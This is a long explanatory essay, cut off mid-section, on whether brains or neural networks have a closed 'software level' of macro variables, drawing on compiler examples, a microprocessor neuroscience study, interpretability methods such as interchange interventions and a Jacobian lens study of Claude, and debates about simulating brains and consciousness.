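Suppose the line c = a + b is to run on the MOS 6502, a processor found in many early home computers, and the compiler has assigned a, b and c to memory locations 16, 17 and 18. The processor has one main working store, the accumulator. The machine code loads the number at location 16 into the accumulator, clears a digit left over from earlier additions, adds the number at location 17, and stores the result at location 18. In memory, these four instructions are just seven numbers:

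165 16 24 101 17 133 18

If locations 16 and 17 contain 3 and 4, location 18 ends up containing 7.

The machine code no longer contains the names, any comments explaining what the line was for, or the types, which state what sort of thing each stored number stands for. The number 65 might be a score or the letter A, and the add instruction treats them alike. Nothing in memory marks which numbers are instructions either, so the 24 in the list could be the command to clear the leftover digit or just the number 24. Someone with only the machine code can still work out a good deal from how the program uses each location. If the program always sends the value at location 18 to the part of the screen that shows the score, c is probably the score.

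Some variables are harder to recover. Consider two lines of source code:

t = 2*a
c = t + b

A simple compiler would calculate t, store it, and then add b. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can instead use a single instruction, available on the processors in most PCs, that adds one number to twice another. With a = 3 and b = 4, c becomes 10, but no register (a small store inside the processor) or memory location holds 6, the value of t in the source code.

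While a is still in its register, anyone can calculate t by doubling it, so t still counts as a macro variable. But nobody can now change t on its own. In the source code, a programmer can set t to 8 and leave a at 3, which makes c 12. In the compiled program, changing a to 4 also makes c 12, but it affects everything else that uses a. (Inside the processor, the doubled number does appear briefly on some wires, so whether t has a physical state of its own depends on which level counts as the bottom.)

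Optimisation can remove a variable more completely. Suppose a program reads characters one at a time, each overwriting the last, and adds 1 to a counter n every time, but never uses n. An optimising compiler deletes the counter. The program's memory may then be the same after five characters as after seven, although n is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second according to the source code. The value of n therefore depends on the machine's history and is not a coarse-graining of its state at any one time. A correct program can thus contain variables that even a complete snapshot of the machine would not reveal.

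The compiler can delete n only because n doesn't affect what the program does. If qualia affect what people say about them, they cannot be like n, but they could be like t. They would then be a step in the best explanation of what the brain does, without a separate physical state for an experimenter to find or change.

### A processor studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502 microprocessor. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, or switches, to produce a simulation accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the state of every transistor without error. They treated the three games as three behaviours of one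 animal.

They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on whichever module is needed, such as an adder. It stores results in registers or in memory. Any student of computer architecture can explain this in terms of such modules, without discussing individual transistors.

In the first analysis, an algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types using only their connections. The types partly matched differences in function. One contained transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next, and another contained transistors that control access to three registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the classification did not show how the processor works.

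Next, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, and none is specialised for a game such as Donkey Kong. Presumably a game fails when its code needs the damaged transistor. In a brain, however, the 186 might look like cells specialised for a particular behaviour.

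Neuroscientists also often describe a neuron by what makes it fire most. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before each pixel appeared, and compared that count with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors switched on much more often before pixels of particular brightnesses. None of the five they illustrate is directly involved in setting the brightness, and the associations probably reflect differences between stages of the game.

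The methods that analyzed many transistors together gave mixed results. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but larger groups were strongly coordinated, as in some recordings from neurons. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. Tests of Granger causality, which rely only on prediction, correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator. In Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

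The last method came closest to searching for macro variables. It summarised the activity of all the transistors with six signals. The researchers chose six because it gave the most interpretable results, then compared the six signals with 25 whose purpose they knew. One of the six matched the processor's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables of the machine. But the clock would pass a test of informational closure simply because it ticks regularly, and neither is much help in understanding what the processor is computing.

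Jonas and Kording discuss several objections to comparing brains with a processor. Brains are noisier and far more parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. The study used fairly basic methods and examined the chip only while the games were starting up. The damage experiments would have been more informative if the task had made the chip repeat one operation. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of component, behaves deterministically, and lets experimenters record or change anything.

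This reply is convincing for the experiments on damage and tuning. Their misleading results come from inferring a part's function from what happens when it is removed, or from what it correlates with, and the same inference can fail in any complex system. The reply is weaker for methods that average over many units. In a large Hopfield network, thousands of neurons carry each overlap, so an average can reveal it. In the 6502, a single transistor can hold one digit of a number, and averaging it with its neighbours loses that digit. If brains store information more like the Hopfield network, averaging may work better on them than it did on the chip.

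Jonas and Kording also set themselves an easier task than recovering a game's source code. Donkey Kong has variables of its own, such as the number of lives left, but they asked only how the processor executes instructions. That is more like asking how neurons compute in general than what a particular person is seeing. One of their suggestions for doing better is to start from a theory, because someone who already suspects that a processor contains adders can look for one.

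### Network weights as compiled code

Researchers can study artificial neural networks in the same way, and those who do often compare them to software. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, to the contents of memory. People who reverse-engineer software usually have no variable names. They must decide how to divide memory into variables and then work out what each one represents. Olah writes that dividing a network's activations into variables is arguably the central task in understanding the network.

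In ordinary software, variables are often easy to find because most bytes in memory hold one thing. Processors operate on whole bytes, so it is efficient to organise information that way. Some networks similarly tend to use one neuron per variable, because they apply a simple function to each neuron separately. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they can't be treated as single variables. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah also points out that training goes directly from an objective to the weights. Unlike ordinary software, a trained network therefore has no source code against which to check a proposed program, and neither does a brain.

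In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by writing the source code first. Their compiler, Tracr, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the row. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its other layers work on each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer.

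One of their examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, it computes two variables:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr builds a graph of its variables and lists the values each could take. It then translates each operation into a block of weights and arranges the blocks in layers. The resulting transformer keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold the first and second variables in the table. Each variable keeps the same place throughout the network, so a researcher who knows the layout can read its value there. But Tracr merges consecutive operations that act on each position separately, so a variable between them can disappear in the same way as t.

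Researchers can use such networks to score methods for recovering programs, or even to train another network to recover them, as in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024). A method that cannot find the variables in a Tracr network is unlikely to find them in a brain. Success on a Tracr network would be weaker evidence that a method works elsewhere, because trained networks are rarely so tidy. Lindner and colleagues kept the known program but made their networks more realistic by training them to do the same computation with fewer numbers at each position. The compressed networks dropped unneeded variables and stored the less important ones in overlapping form rather than in separate places, as trained networks also seem to do.

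### Testing a program by swapping values

A researcher who has guessed what program a network implements can test the guess with an interchange intervention. The researcher replaces part of the network's activity with the activity from a different input, then checks whether the output changes as the program predicts. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the method as a practical test of causal abstraction, a mapping between a low-level and a high-level causal model under which interventions on matching variables have matching effects. Closure, by comparison, concerns prediction without interventions.

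In one of their test tasks, the network receives two pairs of items and must output yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for A, A, B, B and no for A, A, B, C. The proposed program computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two results.

To test whether some group of neurons holds the first result, the researcher runs the network on D, E, F, F and records the activity of that group. The next step is to run the network on A, A, B, C, overwrite the group with the recorded activity, and let the later layers finish. The program makes a definite prediction for the outcome:

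| Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| A, A, B, C with the first result from D, E, F, F | no | no | yes |

Both inputs give the answer "no" on their own, but the program predicts a different answer after the swap. If the neurons merely correlate with the first result and later layers do not use them, the answer will stay "no". The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the network gives the answer the program predicts.

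The variables may not correspond to separate neurons. Suppose two neurons have activities h₁ and h₂, and later layers read the first result from h₁ + h₂ and the second from h₁ − h₂, with 1 for equal and 0 for unequal. On A, A, B, C the neurons are at (0.5, 0.5), and on D, E, F, F they are at (0.5, −0.5). Copying neuron 1's activity from the second run into the first changes nothing, because it is the same in both. Copying neuron 2's activity changes both results to those of the second run, so the answer is still no. To change only the first result, the researcher has to calculate the sum and the difference, replace the sum with its value from the second run, and convert back to neuron activities. This gives (0, 0), and the answer becomes yes.

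Converting the neurons' activities into sums and differences is an example of an alignment map. An alignment map reversibly re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the program's variables. Researchers usually do not know the right map in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search, in which a computer adjusts the map so that swaps in the network have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the program as often as possible. They used only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities.

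### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to almost any program for that task.

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
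2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. Every layer has, for each possible answer, some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the program's steps in their proper order.
5. The network gives the correct answers.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if the calculations have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that the second and third assumptions can fail in some settings.

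The basic idea behind the result is a lookup table. If no two inputs produce the same state in a layer, the layer's state identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use the state to look up the input, work out the value of each variable in the program, and assign the result of each swap to a state that leads to the answer the program predicts. The swaps will then always succeed, but only because the program has been built into the map.

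A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that a computer could find them, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs and tested three kinds of map: one that left the neurons unchanged, a linear one, and a non-linear one that was itself a neural network. With linear maps, the accuracy for the program that compares both pairs was much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers. Taken alone, this drop would suggest where the network represents the results of the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. Even when the network was untrained and had random weights, the most complicated maps reached more than 80% accuracy.

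They repeated the test on language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed program has a variable for whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two larger models learned this task, but non-linear maps matched the program perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

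For a program that simply copied the first item and did the rest in one step, accuracy stayed near chance with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was not powerful enough. In another experiment, they fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on different names, and accuracy was low. This suggests that it would be useful to require a map to work on names it has not seen, as it should if the ABAB variable really belongs to the model. Ordinary testing on held-out data is not enough, because their other maps worked on new examples of the same kind, even in random networks.

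Sutter and colleagues also consider limiting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the network represents its variables linearly, and weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Neither fully solves the problem, because some networks appear to represent some things non-linearly and nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The result for linear maps in the largest language model suggests that these maps reflect what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may also have performed part of the computation themselves.

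The same danger applies to a proposed variable V in the brain. If researchers can use any decoder they like, finding V may reflect the decoder more than the brain, even if interventions have the predicted effects. Philosophers have argued for similar reasons that almost any physical system implements almost any computation, as a later section discusses. To make the identity claim testable, its supporters would have to state in advance which maps from neurons to V are acceptable, and the map would have to work in situations that weren't used to fit it.

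### Words a language model is ready to produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to find variables that a language model can report and use in reasoning. They mostly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Global workspace theory inspired their work. It holds that information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when it is broadcast to many processes at once.

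Their method does not start from a guess about the program. It starts from the model's vocabulary. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity at one position would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand pieces of text. In symbols,

J = average of ∂(final activity at position t′) / ∂(activity in this layer at position t), for t′ at or after t

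The Jacobian lens combines J with the model's usual rule for converting final activity into words, which gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" now or later. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active in the middle layers, and combinations of them account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

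The researchers tested the directions with a form of interchange intervention. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

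Many operations in a program can use the same variable, and some of these directions behaved similarly. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In a wider test with 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may represent small numbers in a way that the lens, which has one direction per token, does not capture.

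The variables also controlled only some of the model's behavior. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked about a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Information about the language was evidently also available elsewhere in the network, and text generation did not depend on the direction that determined the report. A similar result in a brain would suggest that V, which is found by asking people what they see, is only one of several variables that carry the same information.

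The lens has an important advantage over the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested, because Gurnee and colleagues did not adjust it to make a proposed program fit, and the same directions worked for questions not used to calculate them. However, the lens finds variables by their effect on words, so a relation to verbal report is partly built in, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The results on silent reasoning are therefore more informative. To check that the lens directions mattered more than others carrying the same information, the researchers built separate representations of the hidden intermediate steps and split each one into a part the lens could describe and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of cases, although it accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when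 the researchers kept the lens directions fixed.

The researchers do not claim that the model has subjective experience. They study access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, and write that "we take no position on this issue" of how it relates to felt experience. They also list differences from the brain. Information passes through the model's layers in one direction for each token, whereas global workspace theory involves loops between brain regions. It is also unclear whether the model has a counterpart of ignition, the sudden all-or-none spread of activity that the theory associates with conscious access. When the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names, activity in early layers was a matching blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network it usually settled on one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but it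 could also reflect the ordinary tendency of networks to sort inputs into categories.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists outside the company, helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the study's report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer from the AI company Hugging Face, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

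In one experiment on talk about experience, the researchers had Claude describe its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in some of the middle layers. The descriptions remained fluent but became detached and mechanical, with much less language about feelings and sensations. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect. Removing the lens directions had the same effect when the model described the feelings of an imaginary person waiting by the phone for bad news. The simpler explanation is therefore that these directions help the model write about experience in general, rather than that they carry information about some inner state on which its reports about itself depend.

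## Whether brains have a separable software level

A laptop can run an old Atari game without simulating the transistors of the original processor, because the game's code and the player's inputs determine what happens next. If the brain has a separable software level, a computer could likewise run a description of the brain at that level without simulating the chemistry underneath. The description would have to be closed, or nearly so, meaning that its own history predicts its future about as well as the full physical history does. The obvious candidate is a description of the firing of neurons.

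### McLean's argument against a software level

Euan McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no such description is likely to exist. His target is a claim he calls practical computational functionalism. It says that a computer small enough to fit on the Earth could simulate a human brain at some coarse-grained level, at the speed of the real brain, and that the simulation would have the same conscious experience. McLean assumes that there are objective facts about what a system experiences and that its physical properties fix them. The claim then requires a description of the brain that meets three conditions:

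1. It is simple enough for the computer to run, which rules out tracking atoms and molecules.
2. It is causally closed, so its present state and the incoming signals predict its later states without any of the details left out.
3. It encodes every detail of the experience, so that someone with a complete theory of consciousness could read the experience off the description.

McLean starts with the neuron doctrine, the idea that patterns of firing alone govern the mind. An artificial network the size of the brain would need about 10¹⁵ parameters, or roughly four per synapse, which is simple enough to simulate. He doubts that such a network would be closed. Adding the missing details would improve closure but make the simulation harder to run, and he compares finding a suitable level to walking a tightrope.

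McLean argues partly from evolution. Computers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs and one program can run on many machines. A brain only ever runs one program, the mind, so natural selection would not have favoured keeping the two apart. Separation also uses more energy. Neuromorphic computers, which tie the software closely to circuits modelled on neurons, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Finally, evolution builds on what is already there. McLean compares it to a hurried programmer who adds each feature by inserting lines all over the existing code, until every part depends on every other.

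These are good reasons not to expect a brain to have interchangeable programs. They are weaker evidence against closure, because a closed level doesn't need a designer or an evolutionary benefit. For example, the count of molecules in the Ehrenfest model is closed, although nothing selected for it. Neuromorphic computers aren't evidence against a software level, since engineers can describe what these computers compute without mentioning the electrons in their circuits.

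The physiological evidence is more direct. Drawing largely on a 2022 paper by Cao, McLean lists influences on firing that a record of spikes would omit, including ion channels, temperature, blood flow and glial cells (cells in the brain other than neurons). His main example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP carries waves of calcium through astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and these waves affect nearby neurons. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a major cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which can change a neuron's response to its next input in less than a second and affect how readily the neuron releases transmitter. Because ATP affects firing in so many ways, McLean doubts that a simulation could use its average concentration. The spread of ATP also depends on electric fields, ion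 channels and heat, so a simulation that included ATP might need to include those too.

### Which details spoil a description

In the comments on McLean's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that no interesting system is perfectly closed. His laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, but nobody would include the fault in an abstract model of a computer. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees but said that brains have less of it than people might expect. They therefore disagree about which lower-level influences a description can safely leave out.

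Steven Byrnes argued that a higher-level description of a brain can leave out noise. If a room were a tenth of a degree warmer, a few synapses in the brain of someone inside would behave differently, and their train of thought would eventually diverge. But the brain would still be running the same algorithm, with the same memories, skills and goals. Byrnes compared this to the game Super Mario 64 compiled for two processors that store numbers with different precision. The same long series of button presses will eventually lead to different results on the two machines, but both are running the same game.

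This reply works in cases like the following. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter 30% of the times its neuron fires, and the random motion of a few molecules determines whether it does so each time. Someone who could track the molecules would predict each release better, so strictly speaking the firing pattern is not closed. But a simulation can use a random number to decide each release, with a 30% chance of releasing transmitter. It will not reproduce the brain's particular sequence of releases, but every possible sequence will be as likely in the simulation as in the brain.

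Now suppose instead that the probability is 20% when ATP is low and 40% when it is high, that the two levels are equally common, and that each lasts for hundreds of spikes. The average is still 30%, but a simulation that uses the average will now be wrong. For example, it will produce ten failures in a row only half as often as it should:

real synapse: ½ × 0.8¹⁰ + ½ × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.057

simulation: 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

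Adding a variable for the level of ATP would fix this. Rafael Harth similarly suggested in the comments that if a neglected mechanism does matter, it may be easy to replace with some additional code. McLean worries that each addition will require others. But the additions can stop once the remaining influences behave like the independent noise in the first version of the synapse.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds added that McLean also has to show that the mechanisms that matter would take a lot of computation to simulate. Ten extra variables per synapse would add about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers to McLean's 10¹⁵, which would make the problem larger, whereas tracking every transmitter molecule would make it a different kind of problem. The evidence about ATP doesn't settle which of these a simulation would need, because it shows that ATP affects firing but not how much accuracy a simulation would lose by using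 local averages.

There is some evidence that neurons compute more simply than one would expect from their chemistry. Across several brain regions and species, models with no interactions between a neuron's inputs explain most of the variability in its activity. The unexplained variability could still matter if it is systematic, as in the second version of the synapse.

Seth Herd, who worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, defended the neuron doctrine by arguing that if consciousness depended on all these interactions, people would lose it in a magnetic field or when their electrolytes were out of balance. This argument is strong for conditions that vary widely in healthy people with no noticeable effect, but weaker for conditions that the body keeps within narrow limits, since the brain may depend on them. Severe electrolyte imbalances, for example, do cause loss of consciousness.

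McLean tries to achieve closure by adding detail to the firing pattern, but a coarser description might also achieve it. In the Hopfield network, the overlap with a stored pattern is closed even though the state of one neuron is not. Similarly, a variable of a whole population could be nearly closed even if the list of individual spikes is not. Suppose that each of 10,000 neurons fires with probability 0.3 in a short interval, independently of the others. About 3,000 will fire. The typical variation is only 46, or 1.5%, because most of the molecular accidents cancel out. Influences that the neurons share do not cancel. If a change in blood flow raised every probability from 0.30 to 0.31, another 100 neurons would fire, about twice the typical variation. A closed description of the population would therefore have to include the main shared influences.

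A coarser level would still have to meet McLean's third condition. Nate Showell objected that people can sometimes see a single photon, so molecular details must affect the contents of experience. But the eye amplifies the photon's effect, and a coarse description could treat the photon's arrival as an input.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as the same experience. A commenter, JBlack, objected that McLean's argument shows at most that a perfect replica of a particular brain's functioning is unlikely, not that no simulation of a brain could be conscious. McLean replied that he was arguing against the claim that a simulation would have the same experience. In his view, if a conscious experience is just the running of a program, the program must determine every detail of the experience, so any detail that depends on the hardware counts against the theory. In the last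 post of the series, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, he reports that his confidence in computational functionalism has fallen from about 80% to about 30%. He also concedes that his arguments are much weaker against the claim that a simulation would have a similar experience, or some experience.

The identity claim about qualia requires only a variable V that determines how red looks and that forms a nearly closed set with a few other variables. Unlike the view McLean attacks, it does not require a program that predicts every spike.

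### Biological computationalism

Milinkovic and Aru have developed a related view, which they call biological computationalism. In a passage quoted by The NESS (2025), they describe the debate about consciousness as frozen between computational functionalism and biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness is inseparable from the distinctive properties of living brains and bodies. They agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but deny that its computations can be separated from the physical system that performs them.

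Milinkovic and Aru base this on two features of biological computation, according to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*. The first is scale inseparability. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains this as processes at every scale, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, being so closely coupled that changing activity at one scale alters the entire computation. They regard this coupling as a way of saving energy. The second feature is that brains compute with continuous quantities as well as discrete events, because their material is fluid. A University of Tartu text published by Research in Estonia (2026) concludes that researchers should look for the right kind of computing matter instead of the right program. Milinkovic and Aru allow that this matter need not be biological, so an artificial system with the same computational properties could be conscious.

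A level of description can be closed even when scales are closely coupled. Every atom in a gas contributes to its temperature, yet temperature follows its own law. To show that a macro variable is inseparable from lower-level details, researchers would have to find brain states that share the variable's value and history but differ in those details, and that reliably lead to different values later. To show that the brain has no software level, they would have to do this for every plausible macro variable.

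A closed level can also include continuous quantities, such as temperature. A digital computer can only approximate these, and whether this matters depends on whether the rounding errors change the kind of behaviour that results or, as in Byrnes's example of the game, only the particular sequence of events.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (first posted in 2025) notes that Milinkovic and Aru appeal to features of experience such as its unity, its coherence over time and its sensitivity to context. It argues that these features may make it plausible that consciousness involves inseparable scales, but do not establish that such scales are part of what consciousness is. Inseparable scales could just be how evolution happened to implement it.

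*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by formal argument. Mortal computation is Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation so dependent on particular hardware that it cannot continue without that hardware. The paper argues that computational functionalism itself implies that consciousness is a mortal computation and cannot be a Turing computation, the kind that a programmable computer carries out. Because the argument proceeds from definitions and assumptions, it can't establish whether actual brains have a closed level.

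If either view is correct, a quale could still be a macro variable, though perhaps only some kinds of physical system could have it. That would make conscious software on today's computers less likely. Inseparability would refute the identity claim only if no coarse-graining of the brain captured the experience.

### Averaging the activity of a thousand neurons

Recordings can show whether neural activity becomes simpler as researchers group more neurons together. *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 1,485 cells in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track. The cells contained a protein whose fluorescence depends on calcium, which follows electrical activity. A microscope measured the fluorescence 30 times a second over a square half a millimetre across.

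The analysis is based on the renormalization group, a method physicists use to study systems at successively larger scales. In a magnet, for example, they can average neighbouring atoms, then average neighbouring blocks of atoms, and so on. Neurons connect over long distances, so Meshulam and colleagues grouped them by correlation instead of location. They paired the two cells whose activity was most strongly correlated, then the most correlated two of the remaining cells, until every cell had a partner. They added the activity in each pair, rescaled the sum so that its average nonzero value was 1, and repeated the procedure on the pairs. After k rounds, each variable represented a group of K = 2ᵏ neurons.

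If the neurons were independent, the probability that a whole group was silent would fall exponentially with its size. It fell more slowly:

probability of silence = exp(−aK^0.87)

Here a is a constant, and the exponent, which would be 1 for independent neurons, has an uncertainty of 0.03. A group of 256 neurons was therefore silent about as often as 125 independent neurons would be. The summed activity of enough weakly correlated neurons should also follow a bell curve, but the activity of these groups showed no sign of approaching one. Its distribution changed surprisingly little as the groups grew and tended towards a simple exponential curve. Activity also changed more slowly in larger groups, and its timescale lengthened by about 8% each time the group size doubled.

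The researchers found the same pattern in three mice, with exponents that agreed within error bars. No neuron in one mouse corresponds to a particular neuron in another, so these statistics do not seem to depend on the details of the wiring. The procedure also preserved information about the mouse's position, although it did not use position data. Fewer than half of the original cells were place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a particular place, but after several rounds nearly all the grouped variables responded to particular places. A simulated population of independent place cells did not reproduce the scaling, so responses to position alone do not explain it.

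This result is encouraging for anyone looking for macro variables, but it doesn't test closure. That would require comparing two forecasts of a group's activity, one using only the grouped variables and the other adding the individual neurons. Grouping these cells also did not average away what they have in common, so a closed description would probably have to represent it. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a later review, concludes that the evidence so far suggests a simplified description exists. It is not yet known how the coarse-grained variables represent position, or how coarse-graining relates to function more generally.

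### Searching for self-contained variables

Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, came closer to testing closure. They proposed looking for mental states among brain macrostates that form a Markov chain. No general method for finding such macrostates was known, so they looked for metastable ones, groups of microstates that the system seldom leaves. The system usually stays in one long enough that how it entered no longer affects where it goes next.

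Their method estimates the probabilities of moving between microstates and calculates how quickly different kinds of information about the system fade. For example, if a system has a 1% chance at each step of switching between two groups of microstates, information about which group it is in fades over about 50 steps. If all other information fades within 10 steps, the ratio between the two timescales is 5, which suggests that the system has two macrostates.

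Allefeld and colleagues applied this to an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp, from one patient with petit-mal epilepsy. The patient became unresponsive during frequent seizures that lasted several seconds. After removing unusable stretches, the researchers had 71 minutes of data from 19 electrodes. They divided the readings into 32,768 microstates of 32 or 33 readings each.

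The first attempt produced three macrostates with a timescale ratio of 2.15. During seizures, the brain appeared to switch rapidly among all three, because the analysis was following individual EEG waves. The researchers then replaced the raw voltages with the strength and spatial pattern of the dominant oscillation. This produced two macrostates with a ratio of 4.23. One matched the normal EEG and the other the seizures, apart from brief lapses.

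The algorithm had no information about when the seizures occurred, so the match is informative. But the researchers had chosen a patient in whom they expected two distinct states, and they revised the input after seeing the first result. When they removed the strength of the oscillation and kept only its pattern, the largest ratio dropped to 1.21. The method had therefore mainly detected the large waves that seizures produce, which are easy to see in the recording. The researchers also did not test whether knowing the microstate improved the forecast of the next macrostate. Such a test could not have shown that individual neurons were irrelevant, because each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

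Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's method, which they describe in *Dynamical independence* (2023), measures departures from closure directly. Dynamical dependence is the amount of information that the microscopic past adds to a forecast of a macro variable when the forecast already uses the variable's own past. If it is zero, the variable is dynamically independent. The calculation is explicit for linear systems, such as this one with two nodes:

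next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + noise

next x₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.7x₂ + noise

Neither node is independent, because each affects the other. Their sum isn't independent either, since its next value is 0.6x₁ + x₂ plus noise, which depends on more than the sum. But a different combination is:

next (x₁ + 3x₂) = 0.8x₁ + 2.4x₂ + noise = 0.8(x₁ + 3x₂) + noise

So a system whose parts are closely coupled can still have a self-contained variable, though it may be a combination of nodes that is hard to guess. This matters for biological computationalism because a researcher who tried only the nodes and their sum would wrongly conclude that the system had no separable level. But every linear system of this kind with three or more nodes has at least one such combination, or a pair of combinations that are self-contained together, so finding one is not evidence that the system is doing anything interesting.

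In *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*, Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to a simulated neural system with five nodes. They varied the coupling strength, which makes the nodes act together, and the amount of noise, which makes them act separately. When the two were balanced, the emergent structure was concentrated in particular parts of the network, and it spread out as the system moved away from balance. But the balanced system had higher dynamical dependence, meaning that its macro variables relied more on microscopic detail. Milinkovic and colleagues suggest that this dependence may be crucial for sustaining coherent, localised structures.

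If brains operate near such a balance, their most localised macro variables may be far from closed. This would fit the view that Milinkovic later developed with Aru. However, a five-node simulation is weak evidence about a brain with billions of neurons, and the study included no recordings or measure of consciousness. Milinkovic and colleagues say researchers could use the same software on data from living brains.

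### Synergy and the loss of consciousness

Another way to look for a higher level is to compare a whole with its parts. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) divides the information that several sources carry into kinds. Information is redundant when each source provides it on its own, and synergistic when only the sources together provide it. A person who closes one eye can still see colour, so information about colour is redundant between the eyes. The extra information about depth that comes from combining the two views is synergistic.

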